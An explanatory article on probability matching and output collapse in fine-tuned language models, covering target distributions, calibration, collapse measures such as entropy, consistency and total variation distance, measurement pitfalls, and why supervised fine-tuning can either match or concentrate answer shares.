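# Probability matching and collapse in fine-tuned language models

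## What it means to match probabilities or to collapse

The prompt "name a drug I can take for a headache" has several correct answers, including ibuprofen, acetaminophen (paracetamol) and aspirin. Suppose someone sends it to two language models a hundred times each, always in a fresh conversation. One model replies with ibuprofen 36 times, acetaminophen 34 times and aspirin 30 times. The other replies with ibuprofen every time. Every reply is correct, but the models spread their probability over the valid answers differently, which a user can see only across many replies.

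Whether the way a model distributes its answers is a fault depends on the target distribution, which is the share each valid answer should have. The target may be equal shares, the frequencies in the training data, or a distribution given in the prompt. A model matches probabilities when it gives answers in the target proportions. It has collapsed when it puts far more probability on one or a few answers than they have in the target.

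Someone has to choose the target distribution, and the right choice depends on the use. It isn't obvious for headache drugs, since a pharmacist who always suggests the same safe drug does nothing wrong. It is clearer for a researcher who uses a model to simulate a thousand survey respondents, who needs answers in the proportions people would give them, not a thousand copies of the most popular one. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) describes an intermediate case, in which a model always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. This may not harm any single diner, but it takes customers away from the other restaurants.

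### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. If "ibu" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "profen" 0.98 after it, and the end marker 0.9 after that, the reply "ibuprofen" has probability 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.44. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each integer when a prompt asks for a random number. Without the end marker's probability, the figure for "1" would also include replies of "17", which begin with the same digit.

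For a fixed prompt, the model defines one probability distribution over answers, which sampling settings can alter. The main setting is temperature, a number τ that divides the model's raw scores (logits) before they are converted into probabilities, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1.

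Raising the temperature cannot always undo collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that on some prompts asking for a random choice, the two highest logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by more than 14, which amounts to odds of over a million to one. Turning such odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

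Developers build these models in stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the resulting base model is more likely to continue text than to answer a question. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the name and then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token training to example prompts paired with good replies. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two whole replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score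 well on it, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Models that have gone through the later stages give less varied outputs than their base versions, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

### Two meanings of "equivalent answers"

"Ibuprofen", "Try ibuprofen" and "You could take some ibuprofen" are three strings of text and one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a model that, asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. A count of strings finds the model torn between three options. A count of meanings finds 0.9 on Paris, and entropy, a standard measure of spread, falls from 0.94 to 0.33. Their remedy is to add up the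 probabilities of all wordings that share a meaning:

P(answer) = Σ P(reply), summed over every reply that gives that answer.

An answer class is the set of all outputs that give the same answer, however worded. Matching and collapse both concern each class's share, which is the total probability of its outputs. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines a model's distribution over outcomes by the same sum, and adds a class for replies that state no valid outcome, with a target share of zero.

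Ibuprofen and aspirin are equivalent in another sense, since they are different answers and both are fully valid. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from prompts that invite this kind of variety, such as "List a capital city in Africa". It counts two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By that criterion, a story retold with new character names is still the same story, but aspirin and acetaminophen are different answers, because someone who cannot take aspirin benefits from hearing about acetaminophen. The term "equivalent answers" is useful for such pairs rather than for rewordings, which belong to a single class.

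Software that sorts replies into classes can split a class, which makes a repetitive model look varied, or merge different classes, which makes a varied model look collapsed. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools on a thousand pairs of replies at a time. Classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs with the same meaning, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the one fact in question.

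Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement encoder that detects wrong answers better, but it was trained on data that treats any two correct replies to a question as the same answer. That assumption is safe when a question has only one correct answer, such as the capital of France. If the question asks for a headache drug, however, the encoder would put ibuprofen and aspirin into one class and hide the spread of answers that an observer wants to measure.

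### Probability matching in people

The idea of probability matching comes from psychology. In experiments dating from the early 1950s, a person watches a series of green and red lights and tries to predict the colour of each one. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes the typical result. When the order was random and green came on in 70% of trials, people tended to guess green about 70% of the time.

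As a way of being right, this is a poor strategy. If g is the share of trials on which the person guesses green, the expected share of correct guesses is

0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g.

With g = 0.7 this gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and with g = 1 it gives 0.70. The expression rises linearly with g, so every guess of red lowers expected accuracy. The best policy is therefore to guess green on every trial, which psychologists call maximising.

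Many people who match probabilities recognise that always guessing the more likely outcome would earn more once they see that option. In one study by Koehler and James, participants saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green cup and one red, and guessed which cup in each pair hid a coin. They knew that each hiding place had been decided by rolling a die with seven green faces and three red ones. Afterwards, over 40% of those who had matched picked ten greens as the strategy that would earn more. Koehler and James favour the explanation that people quickly form an expectation for the whole series (seven greens, three reds) and base their individual guesses on it. That expectation would have been the right answer if the experimenter had asked how many greens and reds would come up.

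Researchers disagree about how general probability matching is. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) gave adults and baboons closely matched tasks. Under the standard reward procedure, the baboons maximised. By about the middle of 240 trials, the adults were choosing the most often rewarded option more than 70% of the time, and they exceeded 70% by more with three options than with two. On this account, people match mainly when a task is simple enough that they are tempted to look for a pattern.

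Matching loses when someone scores each guess against a single outcome, but it is right when the goal is to reproduce the shares. Language models can make the opposite mistake from the people at the lights, maximising when the task calls for matching. Jang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two numbers, it switched to B, so the instruction had an effect. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, the same model correctly gave 70/30.

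The headache prompt differs from both tasks because every valid reply earns full marks, whereas in the lights task one colour is wrong on each trial. Any division of probability among ibuprofen, acetaminophen and aspirin has an expected score of 1, so neither collapsing nor spreading out changes accuracy. This matters for training because scoring one reply at a time does not reward a model for keeping the spread it had. Arabi and colleagues make the same observation about drawing from a stated distribution, where every outcome with a positive target probability is a valid draw and only its frequency can be wrong.

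### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers use the word "calibration" for two different properties. A model has distributional calibration when its probabilities over the valid answers match the target distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, and distinguish it from calibration of a model's uncertainty about facts. Lovering and colleagues test distributional calibration with a text in which a character blindly draws one marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The text implies a 50.2% probability of red, but GPT-4o assigned it 99.7%.

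Confidence calibration means that a model's confidence in an answer matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.80 should be right. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident.

Matching a target distribution is different from having calibrated confidence. Suppose ibuprofen and acetaminophen are the only valid answers, the target is an equal split between them, and the model's probability for an answer is taken as its confidence in that answer. A model that puts probability 1.0 on ibuprofen is always right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities are as far from an equal split as they can be. A model that puts 0.5 on each drug matches the target exactly but is badly underconfident, because it is always right and its confidence in each answer is only 0.5.

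This conflict does not arise with the lights, because only one colour can come on at a time. If green comes on 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives it 70% has both the right shares and the right confidence. A model can have one without the other when several answers can be correct at once, because the probability that it will output "ibuprofen" is then no longer the probability it assigns to ibuprofen being correct. It can still have both if its confidence comes from something other than the share of one answer, such as the total probability on all valid answers.

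Many practical methods sample a model repeatedly and use the share of samples that give an answer as the confidence in that answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* that this estimate can drop when a question has several correct answers, even if the model is correct just as often. When they ask for the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 of 20 samples say acetaminophen, so the estimate is 0.9. When they ask for any over-the-counter headache drug, 18 of 20 samples are again correct, but 6 say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen, so the estimate for acetaminophen drops to 0.3.

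Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 48.0% accurate on questions with one correct answer and 61.7% accurate on those with six, but its confidence, measured by agreement among its answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Measuring confidence this way cannot distinguish a model that has several good answers from one that is guessing. A model that collapses onto one answer will therefore score as more confident, whether or not it has become more accurate.

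### Collapse and "model collapse"

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar term "model collapse" for a different phenomenon, the decay that occurs when each generation of models learns from text that the previous generation wrote. Rare content disappears first, largely because finite samples miss it. An answer with a true share of one in a thousand has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand, and a model that learns only from that sample then has no example of it to learn from or pass on. Over many generations the distribution narrows and may end up little like the original.

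Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on the output of its predecessors. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 on the original text. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

The collapse seen with the headache prompt can result from one course of fine-tuning on human-written data, without a succession of models, and it can remove answers that were common in the base model. It also need not make the model worse at its tasks, whereas *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse by a decline in performance. The terms get mixed up partly because people use them loosely. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several competing definitions of model collapse. One of them, the disappearance of some modes (distinct clusters) of the real data, is also called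 "mode collapse", the name Zhang and colleagues use for chat models that keep returning variations on a few ideas. The two processes can also occur together, since developers often fine-tune one model on replies that another model wrote.

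## How collapse is measured

There is no standard index of collapse. Researchers use the word for several quantities. They may count whole answers or single tokens, and they may compare a model with a target, with other models, or with its own earlier version. The collapse index defined below is one simple option. It works best alongside a second measure, and a small example shows why.

A post on the forum LessWrong proposes a different "Collapse Index" for classifiers, which measures how often their predictions flip after a harmless change to the input, such as a typo or a paraphrase. A model that recommends ibuprofen however the user words the question would score 0 on that index, but 1 on the index below because it gives only one of several valid answers.

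### The procedure

1. Choose prompts with a known set of valid answers.
2. Fix the target distribution before looking at any output.
3. Draw many independent samples for each prompt, each in a fresh conversation, or read the model's token probabilities directly.
4. Sort the outputs into answer classes, with one extra class for replies that give no valid answer.
5. Compute the share of each class.
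6. Compare the shares with the target, then repeat the steps on the model as it was before tuning.

Puzzles are convenient for the first and fourth steps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark ModeBench from tasks such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two linked points share a colour. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each reply and rewards the correct ones.) The program that checks a colouring also identifies which valid colouring it is, so nobody has to judge whether two replies mean the same thing.

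Sampling works with any model, including one available only through an API. Reading probabilities gives exact values and picks up answers too rare to appear in a sample, but it needs access to the model's scores and is practical mainly for short answers. One answer can also begin with several different tokens, so in the marble task Lovering and colleagues added the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space.

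The extra class for invalid replies matters most for base models. Lovering and colleagues measure the total probability on the valid options and treat the split between them as meaningful only when that total is above about 0.75. On their colour prompts, base models put a total probability of between 0.30 and 0.54 on the two colours, since they often continued the text in some other way. For all but one of these models, the two probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 describe less than half of what the model would output. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can therefore confuse a narrower choice among answers with a greater tendency to answer at all.

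Collapse has to be measured separately for each prompt, and the results then averaged. If a model always answers "oak" when asked for a tree and "rose" when asked for a flower, pooling its replies to both prompts would make it look varied, even though it gives only one answer to each.

### Consistency, entropy and the collapse index

Suppose a prompt has k valid answers, and let pᵢ be the model's share for answer i and qᵢ the target share.

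Consistency is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. Both samples give answer i with probability pᵢ², so

consistency = Σ pᵢ².

The sum of the squared answer probabilities equals 1 when the model always gives the same answer and 1/k when it spreads its replies evenly over k answers. Ecologists use one minus this sum, the Gini–Simpson index, to measure species diversity in a habitat.

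Entropy is a second measure of spread:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and log k when k answers are equally likely. Dividing by log k gives the normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 to 1 regardless of the number of answers.

The effective number of answers expresses entropy or consistency as a count. It is exp(H) for entropy H, measured with natural logarithms, and 1/consistency for consistency. Both equal m when a model divides its replies evenly among m answers. When the shares are uneven, 1/consistency is lower than exp(H) because squaring the shares gives rare answers very little weight.

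None of these formulas contains the target. Total variation distance does:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

This is the amount of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to turn the model's shares into the target's. The collapse index compares only the two entropies:

collapse index = 1 − H(p)/H(q).

The index is 0 when the model's answers are as spread out as the target, 1 when the model always gives the same answer, and negative when its answers are more spread out than the target. If the target gives equal shares to all k possible answers, its entropy H(q) is log k, and the index is one minus the normalised entropy of the model's answers.

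The headache prompt has four valid answers (ibuprofen, acetaminophen, aspirin and naproxen), each with a target of 25%. Suppose a base model gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a tuned model gives them 94%, 4%, 1% and 1% of the time.

| Measure | Target | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
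| Effective number, from consistency | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Collapse index | 0 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

For the base model, consistency is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Its entropy is 1.28 against a maximum of log 4 = 1.39, so the index is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. All the measures show that tuning concentrated the answers, but their scales differ. With four answers, consistency cannot fall below 0.25, and total variation distance from equal shares cannot exceed 0.75. The tuned model's distance of 0.69 is therefore close to the maximum.

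The collapse index can miss a large error when the target is uneven, because it compares only how spread out the model's answers and the target are, not which answers are most common. Suppose the target is 40/30/20/10 and a model gives 10/20/30/40. The two distributions contain the same four numbers in a different order, so their entropies are equal and the index is 0. But the model most often gives the answer that should be least common, and the total variation distance is 0.40.

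When the target is concentrated, the collapse index can be high even though the tuned model is close to the target. For example, if the target is 90/5/3/2 and the tuned model's shares are 94/4/1/1, the total variation distance is only 0.04, but the collapse index is 0.35. The target's entropy is so low that a small drop in the share of rare answers removes a large fraction of it. Anyone who reports the index should also report the total variation distance.

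When a prompt has only one valid answer, the target's entropy is 0 and the index is undefined. High consistency is correct for such a prompt only if the answer is right. A model that always gives Lyon as the capital of France also has a consistency of 1, so these prompts require a measure of accuracy.

### How the target changes the verdict

Equal shares are the obvious target when a user asks for a random pick from a short list. They work badly for open categories, because the result depends on how many answers the researcher lists. Listing a hundred valid headache remedies instead of four raises log k from 1.39 to 4.61 and the same base model's index from 0.08 to 0.72.

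Human answers can serve as a target without such a list. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, with prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", plus one prompt that just asked for a word. Most models received each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for a tree. When people in a study listed as many trees as they could, 31% began with oak. By that standard, the models' combined answers are far too concentrated, though people's answers would also be too concentrated if the target were equal shares.

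However, matching human shares is not always the goal. The people in that study were American undergraduates around 2004, and 66% of them put the United States first when they listed countries. The models named it in two of 820 answers. A developer simulating a survey of those students would consider this a failure, but someone who wants a travel suggestion probably wouldn't.

Frequencies in the training data are harder to obtain, so word counts serve as a rough substitute. Parikh calculated that if the models' own answers were drawn in proportion to how common each word is in large collections of text, the models' favourite answer would come up 12% of the time on average. It actually came up 63% of the time, which is evidence against the idea that models simply echo word frequency. But these counts include other senses of a word, such as "rose" as the past tense of "rise", and a word's frequency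 in general text is not its frequency as an answer to the question.

The reference model is the right target for measuring the change that a training stage caused. Against the base model's 40/30/20/10, the tuned model in the example has a collapse index of 0.78 and a total variation distance of 0.54. This comparison doesn't measure whether the base model's distribution was good to begin with. If the base model had already been at 94/4/1/1, the tuned model would score 0.

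The target distribution is hardest to dispute when the prompt states it. If the prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that always answers A has a collapse index of 1 and a total variation distance of 0.30. A model that answers A and B equally often has an index of −0.13 and a distance of 0.20, so its answers are too evenly spread rather than collapsed. The second model would match the target exactly if the prompt had asked for equal shares.

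### Measures in published studies

Correct-pair collision, which is consistency measured only on correct replies, is the chance that two correct replies to the same prompt give the same solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues mostly report one minus this value, which they call pairwise correct-mode diversity. On one set of graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, and 95.1% of pairs gave the same colouring, compared with the roughly 19% expected if the model had used all valid colourings equally often.

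The restriction to correct replies separates variety from accuracy, which a simple count of distinct correct answers does not. If a model is correct with probability P and gives answer i in a share pᵢ of its correct replies, the expected number of distinct correct answers in K replies is

Σ [1 − (1 − P·pᵢ)ᴷ].

Counting distinct correct answers can make a collapsed model look more varied than a weaker model, because the collapsed model gives more correct replies. A hypothetical weak model that is correct 20% of the time, with its correct replies spread evenly over four answers, produces an average of 1.35 distinct correct answers in eight replies. A collapsed model that is always correct, but splits its replies 94/4/1/1 percent among the four answers, produces 1.43. Correct-pair collision, the probability that two correct replies give the same answer, is 0.25 for the weak model and 0.89 for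 the collapsed one.

Lovering and colleagues use a measure they call relative entropy, defined as H(p) − H(q). The name is unfortunate because most textbooks use it for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a different quantity. A negative value means that the model's distribution is too concentrated. In the four-answer example, the base model scores −0.15 bits and the tuned model scores −1.60 bits. Dividing each score by the target's entropy of 2 bits and reversing the sign gives the collapse index.

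Like the index, relative entropy can't distinguish a model that always picks the more common option from one that always picks the rarer option. In one of the paper's examples, a bag holds 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, so the target is about 34/66. Both models have a relative entropy of −0.93. The paper's second measure, a Wasserstein distance, is 0.48 for the first model and 0.93 for the second.

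Conformity is a different property again, because the comparison is with other models. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal,

−log₂ [(n + 1)/(N + V)],

where n is how many times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers and V is the number of distinct answers in the category. An answer that nearly every other model gives scores close to 0 bits. With about 830 answers from other models, an answer that none of them gave scores nearly 10 bits. A low average means a conformist model.

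A model can give the same answer every time even if most other models give a different one. Asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight runs, while the other models usually said cheddar. Parikh measures consistency separately, as the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples, which is 1/8 for eight identical replies. The two scores have a correlation of 0.85 across the models, partly because a model that gives more varied answers gives rare ones more often. To reduce that effect, Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category.

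Neither score detects collapse by itself. If a thousand models each gave one answer nearly every time, but that answer differed from model to model, every model would be collapsed while the group looked diverse.

Baldelli and colleagues count the fewest possible first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability. If each of the four drugs were a single token, the base model would need three tokens (40 + 30 + 20 = 90) and the tuned model would need one. The measure needs no list of valid answers, so it suits requests such as "think of a city". However, it counts different answers as one if they start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" may. They also draw 100 replies for each prompt and report the fraction that are distinct. This fraction depends on the number of draws. With only four valid answers, even a model that matches the target perfectly cannot score above 4%.

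*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of supervised fine-tuning meant to preserve alternatives, and defines a collapse rate for tokens. The base model writes solutions to 300 mathematics problems. The base model and the tuned model then each assign probabilities to every possible next token at every position in those solutions. At each position, the researchers take the base model's ten most likely tokens, exclude the one that actually comes next, and keep the alternatives that the base model gave a probability of at least 5%. An alternative has collapsed if the tuned model gives it less than 0.1%, and the collapse rate is the fraction of alternatives that have collapsed. For Qwen3-4B, one of the base models, the calculation covered 40,227 alternatives at 87,151 positions.

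The method gives each model the same context, so any difference comes from the models and not from the texts they write. But many of the possible next words differ only in wording. In one passage, after "Now,", the model assigned a probability of one third to each of "divide", "let" and "we", any of which could lead to the same step of algebra.

The threshold is also strict. Applied to whole answers, it would give the tuned model in the four-answer example a collapse rate of zero, because even the rarest drug has a probability of 1%, while the same model's collapse index is 0.80. The LP-SFT measure shows whether alternatives have nearly disappeared, which matters to someone who samples many times hoping to find a rare solution. Concentration, which the collapse index measures, matters more to a user who will see one reply.

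Stories and summaries have no list of valid answers, so researchers measure how much the texts differ. Karouzos and colleagues use four such measures on 16 outputs per prompt:

- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for the number expected by chance;
- the average distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning;
- a classifier's judgement of whether pairs of outputs contradict each other;
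- the Vendi Score, an effective number of dissimilar outputs that runs from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated).

Word-sequence diversity and embedding distance can move in opposite directions. Between the base version of the open model Olmo 3 and its final reasoning version, the word-sequence measure on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final version's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. A researcher who looked only at the word-sequence measure would conclude that training increased diversity.

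For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute the embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. Wrong outputs often differ from one another, so a model that makes fewer mistakes loses some variety harmlessly. A fall in distance suggests collapse only when it occurs among the correct outputs.

### What can distort the figures

Small samples make a model look more collapsed than it is. Ten samples from the four-answer base model miss the 10% answer about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and entropy computed from the observed shares is too low on average. With ten samples, that model's collapse index would average 0.20 instead of 0.08, and even a model that matched the equal shares exactly would average 0.12. With a hundred samples, the base model would average about 0.09, close to its true value.

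Ten samples is nevertheless a common choice. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that entropy over classes of meaning was too low at typical sample sizes, and they borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose ten replies fall into four classes with 5, 3, 1 and 1 members. Two of the ten replies are the only ones in their class, which suggests that the sample covers about 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 of what the model can produce, so the estimated number of classes is 4/0.8 = 5. On biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers, a refined version of this correction cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, depending on the model. They measured the error against an estimate from 100 samples because the true entropy is unknown.

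Consistency has a similar bias, because squaring the observed shares pairs each sample with itself. With eight samples, a true consistency of 0.30 would average 0.39. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by counting only pairs of different samples. If nᵢ of n samples give answer i, the estimate is

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

which is correct on average for any n of at least 2. Since they count only correct replies, a prompt with fewer than two of them drops out. Two models can then end up with averages over different prompts, and part of the gap between them may come from that.

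The rule for grouping replies can create or remove a result. One ModeBench task asks for a short program that returns a divisor of each number it receives, and the benchmark counts programs as different solutions if they return different divisors. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead counted each divisor and its partner as the same (such as 3 and 6 for the number 18), the advantage of one training method over another fell from 0.43 extra solutions per eight replies to 0.08 at one level of difficulty, and from 0.42 to zero at the next. Both rules are reasonable ways to define a new solution.

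Parikh avoids most grouping problems by requiring one-word replies, merging plurals and variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus", and then counting exact matches. The one-word limit can skew answers that are names. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were Picasso, but without the limit the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. Small changes in wording also affect the results, so one phrasing is too little evidence to call a model collapsed on a topic. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", and 88% when Parikh asked a smaller group of models for "a precious stone".

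When a prompt lists the options, their order can determine the model's answer. Lovering and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options whatever probabilities the numbers implied, whereas Llama-3.1-8B tended to pick the second. If every prompt uses the same order, this position bias looks like a preference for red over blue. Reversing the order for half the samples reveals the bias only if the researcher analyzes the two halves separately. A model that always picks the first option answers red every time in one half and blue every time in the other, so the collapse index is 1 for each order. Pooling the halves gives a 50/50 split and an index of 0.

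Sampling settings also change the shares. Besides temperature, many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.95, although the developers of the base model recommend a temperature of 1. Using the same settings for every model makes the comparison fair, but the results then depend on the settings as well as the model. If each drug were a single token, those settings would change the base model's shares from 40/30/20/10 to about 52/32/16/0 and raise its collapse index from 0.08 to 0.28, without any training.

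Researchers may not control the settings of commercial models, so their measurements describe the product as its provider serves it. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make replies nearly identical, the replies of 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including those of every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Among 25 models that let users switch off hidden reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, so the defaults made most of these models more conformist.

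First-token probabilities can differ from the answers that users see, although they take only a single run of the model to obtain. A multiple-choice study might compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token, when the model would actually begin "My answer is" or decline to answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The probabilities also depended more on the format of the prompt than the written answers did, and showed more bias towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally robust only when they agreed, which happened with one of the models tested, Mistral.

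Measuring collapse by the first token alone may overstate how narrow a model's answers are. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. The twentieth most likely token had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. When the researchers forced the model to begin with one of the less likely tokens, it solved the problems almost as often. A first-token measure would show almost total collapse here, but much of that could be fixed phrasing.

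Whole-answer probabilities avoid part of this problem, but they still miss any wording the researcher did not think to list. Researchers can check the probabilities by sampling replies. Baldelli and colleagues compare the target with next-token probabilities and, separately, with 1,000 sampled replies per prompt.

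## What supervised fine-tuning does to the spread of answers

Supervised fine-tuning matches probabilities when the data is right, but with other data the same loss function puts nearly all the probability on one answer. A common summary of post-training, that supervised fine-tuning matches probabilities and preference training collapses them, omits this dependence on the data.

### Why cross-entropy can match probabilities

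The loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's reply. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes this loss one token at a time. At each position, the target distribution puts probability 1 on the example's next token and 0 on every other token.

That looks like a recipe for collapse, but training minimises the average loss over many examples. Suppose answer i makes up a share qᵢ of the examples for one prompt, and the model gives it probability pᵢ. The average loss, called cross-entropy, is

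−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising cross-entropy therefore means bringing the model's shares as close as possible to the data's. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation, although its last line has a minus sign before the entropy where there should be a plus.

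Take a prompt with 100 training examples, of which 70 answer A and 30 answer B. If the model answers A with probability p, the average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of the loss, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 it is infinite, because the model would give zero probability to 30 of the examples. In the experiment with the lights, expected accuracy rose in a straight line, so the best policy was at the extreme. Here the logarithm makes the loss a curve with its minimum at 0.7, the answer's share of the data.

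A single training step shows how the balance comes about. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, treat the logits as free to move independently. A step on one example then raises the logit of its answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that answer's current probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that answer's probability. Averaged over the 100 examples, the push on A's logit is

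0.7(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.7 − p.

At p = 0.7 the B examples push A down exactly as hard as the A examples push it up.

Real models can come close to this optimum. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to pick a random number from 1 to 10, with all ten numbers as equally weighted targets. Before training, two of the models answered 5 more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, the entropy of all three models' answers was between 2.28 and 2.30, where 2.30 corresponds to equal shares. In a second task, they trained the models on 200 first names drawn from US birth records. The models gave 129 to 225 distinct names in 1,000 replies before training and 442 to 490 afterwards, and most of the later replies were names outside the training set. Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models with ordinary cross-entropy on freshly drawn answers, which brought the models closer to distributions stated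 in the prompt.

The model learns the frequencies in its training data, which may not match the target distribution. If the target is an equal split and the data are split 70/30, a model that fits the data perfectly still has a total variation distance of 0.20 from the target.

### When each prompt has one target answer

If all 100 examples answer A, the push on A's logit is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of answering A. This push stays positive for any p below 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) states the general result that if each prompt has one target reply and the model can fit any distribution, the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply probability one.

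The other answers lose probability even though no example marks them as wrong. Suppose the only training example for the headache prompt says aspirin, and the base model starts with the same probabilities as before: 40% ibuprofen, 30% acetaminophen, 20% aspirin and 10% naproxen. The first step raises aspirin's logit by 0.8 units and lowers ibuprofen's by 0.4, acetaminophen's by 0.3 and naproxen's by 0.1, so the logit of the answer that was most likely at the start falls the most.

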